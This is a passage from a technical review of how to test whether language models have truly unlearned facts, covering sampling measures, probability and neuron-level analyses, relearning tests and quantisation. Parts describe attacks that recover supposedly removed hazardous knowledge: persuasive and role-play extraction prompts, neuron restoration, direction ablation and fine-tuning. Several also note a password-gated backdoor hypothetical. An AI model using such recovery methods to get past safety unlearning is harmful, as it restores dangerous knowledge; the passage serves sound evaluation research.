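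The benchmark is also of little use for testing rare facts. Dahal and colleagues include only Wikidata entities with at least 12 links to pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites, so that models are likely to know them. Multi-step questions make this selection harder to avoid, since the model must know every fact in a chain before unlearning for the test to detect that one was lost.

### Does a fact's position predict whether it leaks?

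If connections help a model recover facts, a tester could use a graph to decide which facts to check most carefully. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with two graphs. One has 1,296 entities from the Harry Potter books and 35,922 links, and the other 1,550 entities from Wikipedia articles about US senators and 53,835 links. The links record only that two entities appear near each other in the text, not how they are related.

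The researchers wrote or collected 300 questions for each subject and added three more persuasive versions of each, such as an appeal to emotion or a claim of authority. They score how entangled a question is by the entities it names. For question $x$, with $R$ as a set of prominent entities, the score is

$$\sum_{n \in N_x} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n,R)}$$

where $N_x$ is the set of entities in the question, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often entity $n$ appears in it, and $\text{hops}(n,R)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest prominent entity. A question that names one character, one link away from a prominent one, scores 0.85. Naming a prominent character as well raises the score to 1.85, even if the question still asks for the same fact.

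Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters were more likely to answer high-scoring questions correctly. The correlations, averaged over the question versions, were between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning with WHP, which trains the model to continue the forget-set text with generic alternatives, they fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After unlearning with a second method, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they were between −0.25 and −0.14.

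Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP mostly suppresses answers and leaves the pathways to them intact, and that gradient ascent repeatedly disturbs the weights that well-connected facts share, damaging those facts most. The change of sign appeared for all four models on both subjects, which is good evidence that the two methods behave differently. However, the score is a weak guide to individual leaks. It accounts for only 3–11% of the variation in correct answers after WHP and 2–6% after gradient ascent, based on the squared correlations.

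A predictive model trained on these results did better. Given one question that a language model answered correctly and one that it didn't, the predictive model ranked them correctly 83% of the time. But its inputs also included the unlearning method, the language model's size, the subject and the style of question, and a third of its data came from models that had not unlearned anything. So the 83% doesn't measure how well a graph predicts leaks.

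The predictions' accuracy, at most 78%, is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 20% of answers were factually correct after unlearning. Always predicting "no leak" for the unlearned models would therefore be right about 80% of the time. The published accuracy also covers the original models, though, and for those the same guess would be right less often.

To test whether entanglement causes leaks, the researchers reworded 100 low-scoring questions on each subject to name more entities. The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 69% after WHP and fell from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. The 58-point rise seems far too large for a score that explains so little of the variation. Naming the specific bill instead of "the legislation" also gives the model a much better clue, regardless of the graph's structure.

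The persuasive questions complicate the explanation further. Questions that appealed to authority had the highest entanglement scores on average, so they should have drawn out fewer correct answers after gradient ascent, but they drew out more in all eight combinations of model and subject, by 5 to 17 percentage points. A tester could reasonably use a graph to find questions, but low scores aren't a good reason to skip isolated facts.

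### Damage at increasing distances

Borisiuk and colleagues, in their work on UNLamb, checked for damage to facts that shared a subject or an answer with the forget set. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, extend this to a whole range of distances. They define the ripple effect of unlearning concept $c$ as

$$R_c(x) = \text{average of } U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')$$

where the average covers every concept $c'$ at distance $x$ from $c$, and $U$ is the accuracy of the original model $\theta$ or the unlearned model $\theta'$ on questions about $c'$. The result is a curve. An ideal method would usually show a large drop near the target and little or none far away, though how quickly the drop should fade depends on what the developer wants to remove.

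The test starts from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, which a language model reduced to 584 topics. A search system then listed up to 1,000 English Wikipedia articles for each topic, in order of similarity, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions from each article. Merging duplicates left 352,961 questions.

Rinberg and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. All of them lowered accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. It recovered smoothly with ELM, a method that erases knowledge and is designed to keep the model fluent. Gradient difference and a method called TAR caused steep losses at every distance. The curves were almost the same on three other models, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

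Earlier evaluations found only small losses for these methods on MMLU. However, the MMLU average can hide damage to related subjects, as it did for CUT. A curve shows that damage and lets a developer compare methods with similar MMLU scores.

Accuracy fell much further on WMDP's own questions than on questions about their closest neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular questions and leave the surrounding concepts mostly intact. Other explanations are possible. The methods don't normally train on WMDP's biology questions themselves, because the usual forget set for those questions consists of research papers. WMDP also asks about specialist details, while a question based on an encyclopaedia article may be easier to answer from general knowledge.

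A target's nearest neighbours aren't always related to it in meaning. For Agent Orange, the military herbicide, the seven nearest articles include an album called *Agent Orange*, the food dye Citrus Red 2 and the blood orange. There is no reason to expect unlearning herbicides to damage knowledge of fruit, so counting such articles as near neighbours makes the damage to closely related knowledge look smaller than it is.

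Distant questions can have the opposite problem. The test has about 2,700 questions at each of its 999 steps of rank, or roughly 2.7 million in total, but only 352,961 are distinct. Each question therefore appears seven or eight times on average, at various distances from various topics. A question about a virus may be far from one target but right next to another that the model has also unlearned, so some of the damage that appears distant may be close to a different target. Measuring each question's distance from its nearest target would avoid this.

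Relying on Wikipedia also hides damage to knowledge that has no article. A vaccine researcher may need to know which cell line to use or how to store a sample. Those facts could be closely related to the forgotten papers and badly damaged by unlearning, but the curve would not show it. Rinberg and colleagues designed the system to work with other collections, such as textbooks, so a tester with a specialist library could replace Wikipedia and keep the rest of the procedure.

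### Should unlearning remove the supporting facts too?

Removing every fact that supports a target would destroy a lot of legitimate knowledge. A model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from the facts that Arthur is the father of both and Molly is the mother of both. Blocking this inference by removing all the supporting facts would mean erasing four parental relationships, which also help answer many other questions.

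Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, answer that breaking a chain requires removing only one of its links. For each target, they find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every known path. If $\mathcal{K}_e$ contains all the sets that would do this for target $e$, and $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, the set to remove is

$$C_e^* = \arg\min_{C \in \mathcal{K}_e} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

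This is known as a minimum cut. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.80 that he is Ginny's father, 0.97 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.85 that she is Ginny's mother. The minimum cut removes the two facts about Ginny and keeps the two about Ron, because the combined confidence of the removed facts, 1.65, is the lowest of any possible cut.

To test the idea, the researchers extracted a graph of 1,862 entities and 4,122 triples from the seven Harry Potter books. For each of two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. They searched for paths by questioning the model and by decoding names from its internal activations. On Gemma, adding the decoded names raised the number of valid paths found from 828 to 1,376, but searching the graph built from the books found 2,794. Removing only the paths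 found through the model's own output could therefore leave many others intact.

They then compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus all the supporting facts found, and the targets plus only the facts in the cut. For Qwen, these contained 100, 616 and 236 facts. The table gives results for two of the ten combinations of model and method. "Support removed" is the average fall in the strength of the supporting paths. Each path is as strong as its weakest link, and any wrong answer reduces its strength to zero.

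| Model and method | Facts to forget | Support removed | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | Targets | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| | Targets and all support | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Targets and cut | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain training | Targets | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| | Targets and all support | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| | Targets and cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

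After the models unlearned only the targets, 43–89% of the support remained on Gemma and 16–45% on Qwen, depending on the method. Multi-step routes can therefore survive, as they did on Gemma, but most had already gone on Qwen. This may be because the targets support one another. For example, facts about the Weasley siblings are links in the paths to other facts about the same siblings.

The objection holds for Gemma, where removing all the supporting facts with NPO destroyed the model. The cut avoided this and removed more support than unlearning the targets alone. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the cut worked only because its forget set was larger. On Qwen, they gave the target-only runs the same number of examples, 236, and the cut still removed more support with all five methods.

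But the advantage was often small. With plain NPO, the cut increased the support removed from 0.89 to 0.93 but reduced the share of unchanged neighbouring answers from 0.87 to 0.78. The result was much better for NPO with retain training, where the support removed rose by 17 points and the share of unchanged answers fell by 3 points.

The measure of neighbouring answers leaves out all the facts on the supporting paths, including those the cut deletes. If the model forgets who Ginny's parents are, the table doesn't count this as damage. Wei and colleagues make the same exclusion when they measure damage. Excluding these facts makes sense if they are legitimate targets, but the objection is that they aren't. A tester should report how many of the supporting facts each method removed and how many other questions the model fails to answer as a result.

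The experiment also measures whether the model still accepts the supporting facts, but not whether it can infer the target from them. Training the model to forget supporting facts will naturally improve that score. Questions that require the whole chain of facts would better test whether forgetting some of them prevents the model from inferring the target.

Weighting each fact by the model's confidence in it makes the cut favour removing specialised facts, which the model tends to be less sure of. This would probably work well for the Corvane 40. The model is likely to be surer that nitrile rubber swells in toluene than that this particular pump has a nitrile seal, so the cut would remove the fact about the pump and keep the chemistry. But when a path runs through another manufacturer's obscure pump, that pump's facts will have the lowest weights, so the cut will favour removing them although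 nobody asked for that. A developer could avoid this by giving a high weight to every fact in the retain set, however unsure the model is of it.

As with shared facts, whether an inference counts as a failure depends on the request. A manufacturer that only wants its manual removed has no reason to object if the model can infer the same facts from other documents, but a person who wants a private address removed has reason to object if the model can infer it. Even in the second case, removing the public facts that support the inference makes sense only if an attacker couldn't easily look them up and include them in the question.

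## Testing whether unanswered facts are still stored

A model that fails every direct and indirect question about a fact may still store that fact in its weights. This matters to anyone who publishes a model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) criticise most evaluations for testing only a model's behaviour, not what remains inside it. Testers can check for stored facts in several ways, and the more revealing ones generally need more access to the model.

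| Measure | Access needed | What a positive result shows, once guessing is ruled out | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Prompts | The model still gives the answer some of the time | The answer may be too improbable to turn up |
| Probabilities of right and wrong answers | Probabilities for chosen text | The model still favours the right answer | Something may be disrupting the calculation inside the model |
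| Comparison of internal activity | Weights, and preferably several reference models | The model differs inside from one that never learned the facts | The difference may be in a part nobody measured |
| Relearning test | Weights, or permission to fine-tune | Facts return that the new training did not supply | Some other training might bring them back |

### Asking one question many times

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. A single reply can miss an answer that the model gives one time in fifty. The measure leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing reply among $k$:

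$$\text{leak@}k(q) = E\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} s(y_j)\right]$$

Here, $y_1$ to $y_k$ are separate replies to question $q$, and $s$ scores how much of the answer a reply reveals, from 0 to 1. If each reply either reveals the fact or doesn't, a tester can collect $n$ replies, count the $c$ that reveal it, and estimate leak@k as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a tester asks an unlearned model 200 times what the shaft seal of the fictional Corvane 40 pump is made of, and 4 replies give the correct answer, nitrile rubber. Then leak@1, the chance that a single reply reveals the answer, is 2%, and leak@50, the chance that at least one of 50 replies does, is 69%. Repeated replies to one wording are independent, unlike replies to different rewordings, so this calculation doesn't exaggerate the effect of more attempts.

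But a model that guessed nitrile rubber in 4 of 200 replies would also have a leak@50 of 69%, so the score is informative only when compared with the score for a reference model or for questions about invented pumps.

A leak@k of zero is weak evidence that the fact is gone. If the answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 2% chance that it appears in any of 200 replies. Nucleus sampling may exclude it, so a tester should turn that setting off.

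### The Microsoft study of TOFU

Prompts written to extract an answer need no more access than repeated questions do. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tried them on models that had apparently passed a standard test. Microsoft Research presented the results in November 2026 in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU's invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Four change the model's weights: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which rewards plausible alternative answers as well as penalising the original ones. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, add material to the prompt instead.

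They first measured forget quality, which is TOFU's main score. It is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a reference model, so a value near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference. They then attacked the four methods that change the weights. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play and claims of authority, and revised the ones that failed. A third model gave each reply a leakage score $\ell_i$ from 0 to 1. The recovery rate over $N$ replies is the share that score above 0.2:

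$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\ell_i > 0.2]$$

The table covers the smallest forget set, with 40 questions about two authors.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | Not attacked |
| SPUL | 0.266 | Not attacked |

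SimNPO's forget quality is almost perfect, yet its recovery rate is only 13 points below that of a model that has unlearned nothing. A statistical test on only 40 questions could miss a sizeable difference. But NPO, SimNPO and AltPO also scored at least 0.924 on forget sets of 200 and 400 questions, so the small set doesn't explain their high scores.

The recovery rates are harder to trust because some of the answers are easy to guess, and Gupta and colleagues compare the rates with the original model's but not with those of a model that never learned the facts. In their main example, an attack on the SimNPO model reveals that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Another reply counted as a leak gives the author's gender as male.

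The scoring model also makes mistakes. One model said the author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, but the reply scored 0.739 and counted as a recovered fact. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with three verdicts. Two were wrong answers counted as leaks, and one was a real leak that scored 0.190, just under the threshold. The researchers picked the ten replies for variety, so this check can't be used to correct the overall rates.

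Other replies are much better evidence. After NPO, one model repeated a full sentence from the training data about how an author's style was shaped by his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. After AltPO, another correctly said that an author had won the Prix Goncourt. A model that had never seen these biographies would be very unlikely to produce either reply. Guessable questions can't easily explain all the leaks, because the same questions would then leak under every method. The leakage scores of different methods were barely correlated (−0.02 to 0.29), although errors by the scoring model would also weaken the correlation.

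The attacks may explain less of the gap between forget quality and the recovery rate than it first appears. One of the eight attack styles only adds a request for a full factual answer to the original question, yet it recovered 77.5–82.5%, more than several of the elaborate styles. Some of the gap may come from the change of measure, since forget quality depends on probabilities and the recovery rate depends on the content of replies. Scoring replies to the plain questions by their content would show how much is due to the attacks and how much to the measure.

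The researchers also asked the models the questions in seven other languages and counted only 2.95% of the replies as leaks. This is weak evidence that translation doesn't work as an attack, because they counted a reply as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3, and a correct reply in Arabic shares almost no words with an English reference answer. The rates by language fit this explanation, since German had the highest, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

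### Which answer does the model favour?

A tester who can see the model's probabilities doesn't have to wait for an improbable answer to appear. With multiple-choice questions, the tester can remove the letters A to D, calculate the probability of each answer's text, and check whether the right one comes first. Let $K$ be the questions that the original model answered correctly, $a_i^*$ the right answer to question $q_i$ and $a_{ij}$ the available options. The share of previously known answers that still rank first is

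$$R = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\mathbf{1}\left[P_\theta(a_i^*\mid q_i) = \max_j P_\theta(a_{ij}\mid q_i)\right]$$

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied this kind of comparison to published models from which other researchers had tried to remove WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They did the work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

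Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports on a study of 23 unlearned models whose scores on the usual multiple-choice test had fallen towards the level of guessing. In 14 of them, the right answer still had the highest probability for most questions the original model had answered correctly.

Chance alone would put the right answer first 25% of the time, which is too low a standard here, even though there are enough questions to rule out bad luck. The questions a model gets right will include many where it can work out the answer or where the right answer sounds more plausible than the others. On those questions, a model would still beat 25% if it had lost every relevant fact.

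Lucky guesses distort $R$ in the opposite direction. Llama-3-8B, for example, scores about 47% on these questions. If it answered some from stored facts and guessed the rest, about 30 percentage points of that score would come from stored facts and about 17 from lucky guesses, so over a third of $K$ would be luck. If the model kept all those facts and guessed again on the other questions in $K$, $R$ would be only about 72%. The threshold of one half is therefore a reasonable dividing line, but it doesn't separate complete retention from complete loss.

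The mismatch between WMDP's cybersecurity questions and its forget documents also affects this result. A method that removed only what was in those documents would probably count among the 14, so the result doesn't show that the methods failed to remove the documents' contents. Infobae reports that the researchers hold a similar view, that a technique that really erased the information might do badly on today's tests.

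An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three model families and found a strong correlation between the accuracy of the models' replies and that of their internal answer scores. They conclude that unlearned models are unlikely to hide knowledge by changing the format of their answers.

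Both findings can be true. Two measures can be correlated even if one is always well above the other. A model may also be unable to connect its knowledge with the letters A to D. Its reply and its scores for the letters would then both be wrong, even though the text of the right answer still ranked first.

Jang and colleagues found that RMU and a method called TAR held up well against their prompts, but ELM did not. Adding irrelevant text in another language before the question brought the ELM model's accuracy back to 57.3%.

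### Looking for the change inside the model

A tester with access to the weights can find out what unlearning changed. Shone and Dunlap studied individual neurons, the small units that each add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity when they fire. They compared these neurons before and after unlearning and found two main patterns.

Infobae reports that, after unlearning with the methods that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text and stayed weak on other text. The extra activity interferes with the calculation of the answer without removing the facts behind it. RMU's loss function encourages a very similar effect, since it pushes the activations for all forget-set text towards one meaningless point.

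With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the models seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the output. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026) that neurons that normally respond to any text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times with TAR. That would explain why these methods also damage unrelated abilities. These results also show how a method can do well when tested with prompts, as TAR did for Jang and colleagues, and still leave the knowledge in place.

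To test these explanations, the researchers tried to reverse the changes. According to Ifeng, each model had about 460,000 neurons, and in some models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state meant that suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

For two methods, CUT and K-FADE, they instead removed a single direction from the model's internal activity. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the usual way to do this is

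$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

The share of right answers ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. If these percentages refer to the same questions as the count of 14, the CUT and K-FADE models started below 50% and would have been among the nine models that seemed to have forgotten. The probability test can therefore miss stored knowledge, and 14 is probably an underestimate.

Linear probes are a more common way to examine a model's internals. They can detect information in the activations while the model processes a question, but not information in the weights that never reaches the activations. For instance, probes on RMU models score badly, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

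### Comparing the inside with a reference model

Comparing an unlearned model with its earlier version shows what has changed, but not whether it now resembles a model that never learned the material. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, tested for that resemblance in image classifiers. They trained models to recognise ten kinds of object, made them unlearn one kind, and compared them with ten models trained from scratch without it.

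The measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose $X$ and $Y$ contain two models' activations for the same images, with one image per row, after subtracting the averages. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

$XX^\top$ contains the similarity between the first model's representations of each pair of images, and $YY^\top$ contains the same for the second model. The numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for the size of their entries. A CKA of 1 means that both models have the same pattern of similarities among the images, even if they use different neurons to represent them.

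The table gives the average CKA with the ten retrained models for some of the methods tested.

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.65% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 0.915 |

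All four methods cut accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, as retraining did, but none came close to 0.800. SSD's 0.603 is almost the same as the original model's 0.580, which suggests that SSD changed the model's outputs much more than its representations of the images.

A low CKA score doesn't measure how much knowledge is left, though. SCRUB and Amnesiac scored lower than the original model, which still had all its knowledge. Amnesiac's score of 0.087 means it changed the representation drastically and differently from retraining, which could reflect damage rather than retained knowledge.

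Retrained models differ from one another too, so Yong and colleagues use all ten to establish the normal range. They repeatedly resample the ten models, recalculate the range and check whether the unlearned model falls outside it. If it does at least 95% of the time, they count this as a detected mismatch. If it does at most 5% of the time, they report no sign of a mismatch, but stress that this doesn't certify complete forgetting. Their definition of the test shows why, since a model's outputs can match a retrained model's perfectly while its internal activity differs, and other differences could escape CKA in the same way.

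Most testers could make this comparison for language models only with small models and invented facts, like those Yang and Yeung used. CKA also needs many examples at once, so testers can use it to assess a set of passages but not to check whether the model still stores a single fact, such as which seal a pump uses.

### Training on some facts to see whether others return

In an older kind of relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model on the removed facts and count how many steps it takes to learn them again. If it needs 20 steps for these facts but 100 for new facts of equal difficulty, it has presumably kept some of the removed information. But the training supplies the answers used in the test, so it is hard to tell whether the model remembered them or learned them again.

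In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a fine-tuning test that avoids teaching the model the facts it checks for. They split the facts meant to be removed into two groups, $T$ and $V$, so that the facts in $V$ couldn't be worked out from those in $T$. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on $T$ only, then tested it on $V$. If fine-tuning on some people's birthdays brings back other people's birthdays, the model must have kept them, because they weren't in the fine-tuning data.

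Facts in $V$ can return because unlearning often makes one broad change that affects all the targeted facts. If a method has only blocked access to them, training on any of them can restore access to the rest.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the experiment, describes how the datasets kept the two groups apart. In one dataset, $T$ and $V$ never shared a subject. Another came from WMDP, excluding repeated questions about the same fact and questions that test skills rather than facts, such as one about what a short program will print. Another dataset paired random names with random years of birth, which the models first had to learn by fine-tuning. The unlearning methods included gradient difference and RMU.

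For facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning on $T$ brought accuracy on $V$ back to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. This percentage includes some guessing. If a model originally scored 80% on four-option questions, 88% of that is 70.4%, but guessing alone would score 25%, which is 31% of the original score. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the recovered share from 88% to 83%, so most of the knowledge had survived even after correcting for guessing.

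In a corrected version of the dataset, the test recovered none of the lost accuracy on random facts taught by fine-tuning. The same test therefore gives opposite results depending on how the model learned the facts, which agrees with the evidence that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove. This is a serious problem for TOFU and every other benchmark that teaches a model invented facts shortly before unlearning, because a method that passes a relearning test on invented authors may fail on facts the model learned in pretraining.

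Unlearning doesn't always remove invented facts. The TOFU model that repeated a whole sentence after NPO had clearly kept it, and Yang and Yeung found traces of freshly taught facts in most of their unlearned models. Such failures are still informative, because if a method can't remove facts that are only a few hundred training steps old, there is little reason to expect it to remove older ones.

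Later researchers have also used the relearning test, sometimes in a looser form. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on a few paragraphs about each of their 18 concepts and then asked multiple-choice questions about it. RMU had cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 22.8%, slightly below chance, but after this fine-tuning, accuracy for the existing methods was 70–76%.

Their own method, EMBER, also edits the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. Combined with edits to other layers, it kept accuracy after relearning to 35%. This large improvement suggests that the other methods missed one of the places where models store knowledge. But the paragraphs about Harry Potter used for relearning can easily contain the answers to the test questions, so this design needs a check for overlap, which Deeb and Roger's design has built in.

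A negative result proves less than a positive one, even with a careful division of the facts. In a comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, one reader imagines a model that reveals the hazardous information only when given a secret password. The information would still be in the weights, but a tester without the password would recover nothing and conclude that it was gone.

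### Did the test teach the answer?

Most of these results suggest that unlearning is shallow. Feng, Xu and colleagues question this evidence in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They argue that some evaluations put a lot of new information into the model, and so may re-teach the knowledge they are meant to detect. They also found that results vary greatly between tasks and that many evaluations depend on spurious correlations. In their view, current tests may understate or overstate how well unlearning works.

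Suslik and colleagues' results show how much the question format can matter. After RMU, Gemma-2-2B correctly answered 43.4% of the multiple-choice questions about the removed concepts but only 7.3% of the same questions in open form. Guessing explains part of the difference. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 25% of the answers, still more than three times the open-ended figure. A tester who used only open questions would have judged the unlearning far more successful. A model may also be able to guess an answer from a spurious correlation in the question, as when Mr Al-Kuwaiti's name predicts where he was born.

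Feng and colleagues propose that evaluations should add as little information as possible and reflect the task people will use the model for. Several existing experiments already meet the first condition to some degree.

Deeb and Roger divide the facts so that the tested answers are not in the training data. Training on $T$ can still help in other ways, for example by teaching the model the format of the questions or which answers are common. The random birthdays are a useful check on this. The same kind of training recovered nothing there, so whatever it taught the model about answering questions was not enough to produce the right years.

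Fine-tuning on unrelated material gives stronger evidence that the facts are still stored. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports recovering most of the supposedly removed abilities with methods that include fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples. Those ten examples can't teach a model hundreds of facts about biology, so re-teaching is not a plausible explanation for the recovery.

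Some controls involve no training. One is quantisation, which developers often use to compress a model by rounding its weights to a small number of permitted values. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites work by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the inventors of NPO) in which rounding the weights to 4 bits brought back a substantial part of the forgotten knowledge.

The likely reason is that unlearning often changes each weight only slightly. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.43, and the nearest values the compressed model can store are 0.4 and 0.5. Both versions round to 0.4, so compression undoes the change. Rounding adds no facts to the model, so any that return were still stored after unlearning. A developer could therefore test the full model, find none of the removed facts, and then release a compressed version that can produce them.

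The experiments by Shone and Dunlap differ in how well they answer the objection. Restoring neurons to their earlier state copies part of the original model into the unlearned one, which might bring back some of the missing facts. A few dozen neurons out of 460,000 can't hold much, and restoring random neurons had almost no effect, but the neurons they restored were those with the most relevant changes from unlearning. Removing one direction gives clearer evidence because the same subtraction applies to every question, so it can't contain the separate answers to hundreds of them.

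Another possibility is that unlearning only teaches a model to refuse, so that it can answer again as soon as the refusals stop. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* took models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material by six methods and looked for a direction in their activations that produces refusals. It found a clear direction for only one method, where removing it cut refusals from 98% to zero. For the other methods, something more than refusal was probably suppressing the answers.

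A relearning test can include most of these safeguards at once. The tester gives three models the same training on $T$ and measures their accuracy on $V$: the original model ($A_o$), the unlearned model ($A_u$) and a reference model that never learned either group ($A_n$). The share of the recoverable knowledge that survived unlearning is then

$$\rho = \frac{A_u - A_n}{A_o - A_n}$$

If the three accuracies are 60%, 50% and 35%, $\rho$ is 0.6. Dividing 50 by 60 gives 83%, which overstates how much knowledge survived, because the training and some guessing account for 35 points in every model. When there is no reference model, the tester can estimate $A_n$ from questions about invented items that are as easy to guess as the real ones.

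### Which of these tests cover rare facts?

Much of this evidence comes from material that is easy to test. Gupta and colleagues used TOFU's invented authors, Yong and colleagues used images, and Suslik and colleagues used prominent subjects such as the Second World War. Available software encourages this. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, notes that the OpenUnlearning toolkit has built-in support for adversarial tests only on TOFU. Its extraction attacks therefore cover only TOFU, and its relearning tests were small and used a single random seed.

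Researchers have studied specialised knowledge more when it is hazardous. They have used the WMDP benchmark in experiments that compare probabilities, change individual neurons, and test whether models relearn the material from related and unrelated data. These results are the closest guide to testing technical facts, because the models learned the material in pretraining and the questions require expertise.

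But specialised facts aren't necessarily rare. A well-known hacking tool may appear on thousands of web pages, and none of these WMDP results are broken down by how often each fact appears in the training data. Krishnan and colleagues did count appearances, but their facts were common enough for a trivia quiz. Calderon and colleagues tested whether rarer facts were stored, but only in models that had not unlearned anything.

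The usual relearning test also needs to be changed for rare facts. Deeb and Roger compare accuracy after relearning with accuracy before unlearning. But a model may be unable to recall a rare fact even before unlearning, and training on similar facts may make it easier to recall. The unlearned model could then score higher after relearning than the original did, and the recovered share would exceed 100%. Giving the original model the same training, as in the formula for $\rho$, avoids this.

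Keeping the two groups independent is hard when all the facts come from one document. If $T$ includes the seal material of a pump closely related to the Corvane 40, the unlearned model could infer the Corvane 40's seal material from it. The tester could put all the facts about related pumps in the same group and use the knowledge graph to find links between the groups.

The test also needs many facts. With only 50 facts in $V$, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. In the example above, the original and unlearned models differed by only 10 points, so 50 facts could not reliably distinguish 60% survival from complete survival. With 500 facts the margin falls to about 4 points, but few manuals contain 500 facts that a model has learned. A tester would probably have to combine many documents from the same field, and the result would then apply to the field as a whole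 rather than to any one manual.

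## Estimating how many facts the test missed

Every test so far starts from a list of facts, and a fact can be missing from both the forget set and the test. Unlearning never targets such a fact and no question checks for it, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the model has forgotten it. A fact missing from only one of the two is less of a problem, because the test may catch it or unlearning may remove it.

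### Why an unlisted fact survives

Suppose the forget set for the Corvane 40, the fictional pump, includes its seal material, nitrile rubber, but not the 80 °C limit on its casing temperature. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of "nitrile rubber", but it affects the model's recall of the temperature limit only by changing weights that the two facts share.

Kim and colleagues found that such side effects weaken an unlisted fact about an author hardly more than a fact about any other author. The same pattern appeared with three larger forget sets. After they subtracted this general damage, their measure of the remaining effect was 0.57 to 0.97 for the listed facts and −0.01 to 0.03 for the unlisted ones. The effects of broader methods may spread further, since RMU lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score by much more than the forget documents seem to explain.

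A forget set can also leave out much of the text the model learned from. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched training data for songs and books that a model should stop reproducing. They found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one collection. Lines also appeared elsewhere, including in a Python file and a sandwich review.

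They then built forget sets with BM25, a standard keyword search, and applied SimNPO to six models. The number of passages the models could reproduce fell by only about 21% on average for the works they were supposed to forget, and by 23–26% for works they were meant to keep, so the unlearning didn't target the right works. When Jha and colleagues instead used the exact passages from the test as the forget set, the models stopped reproducing almost all of them, though unlearning still damaged other content. These results concern word-for-word text. Keyword search would probably find even fewer of the sources for a fact, because people can state a fact in many ways.

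### Testing beyond the forget set

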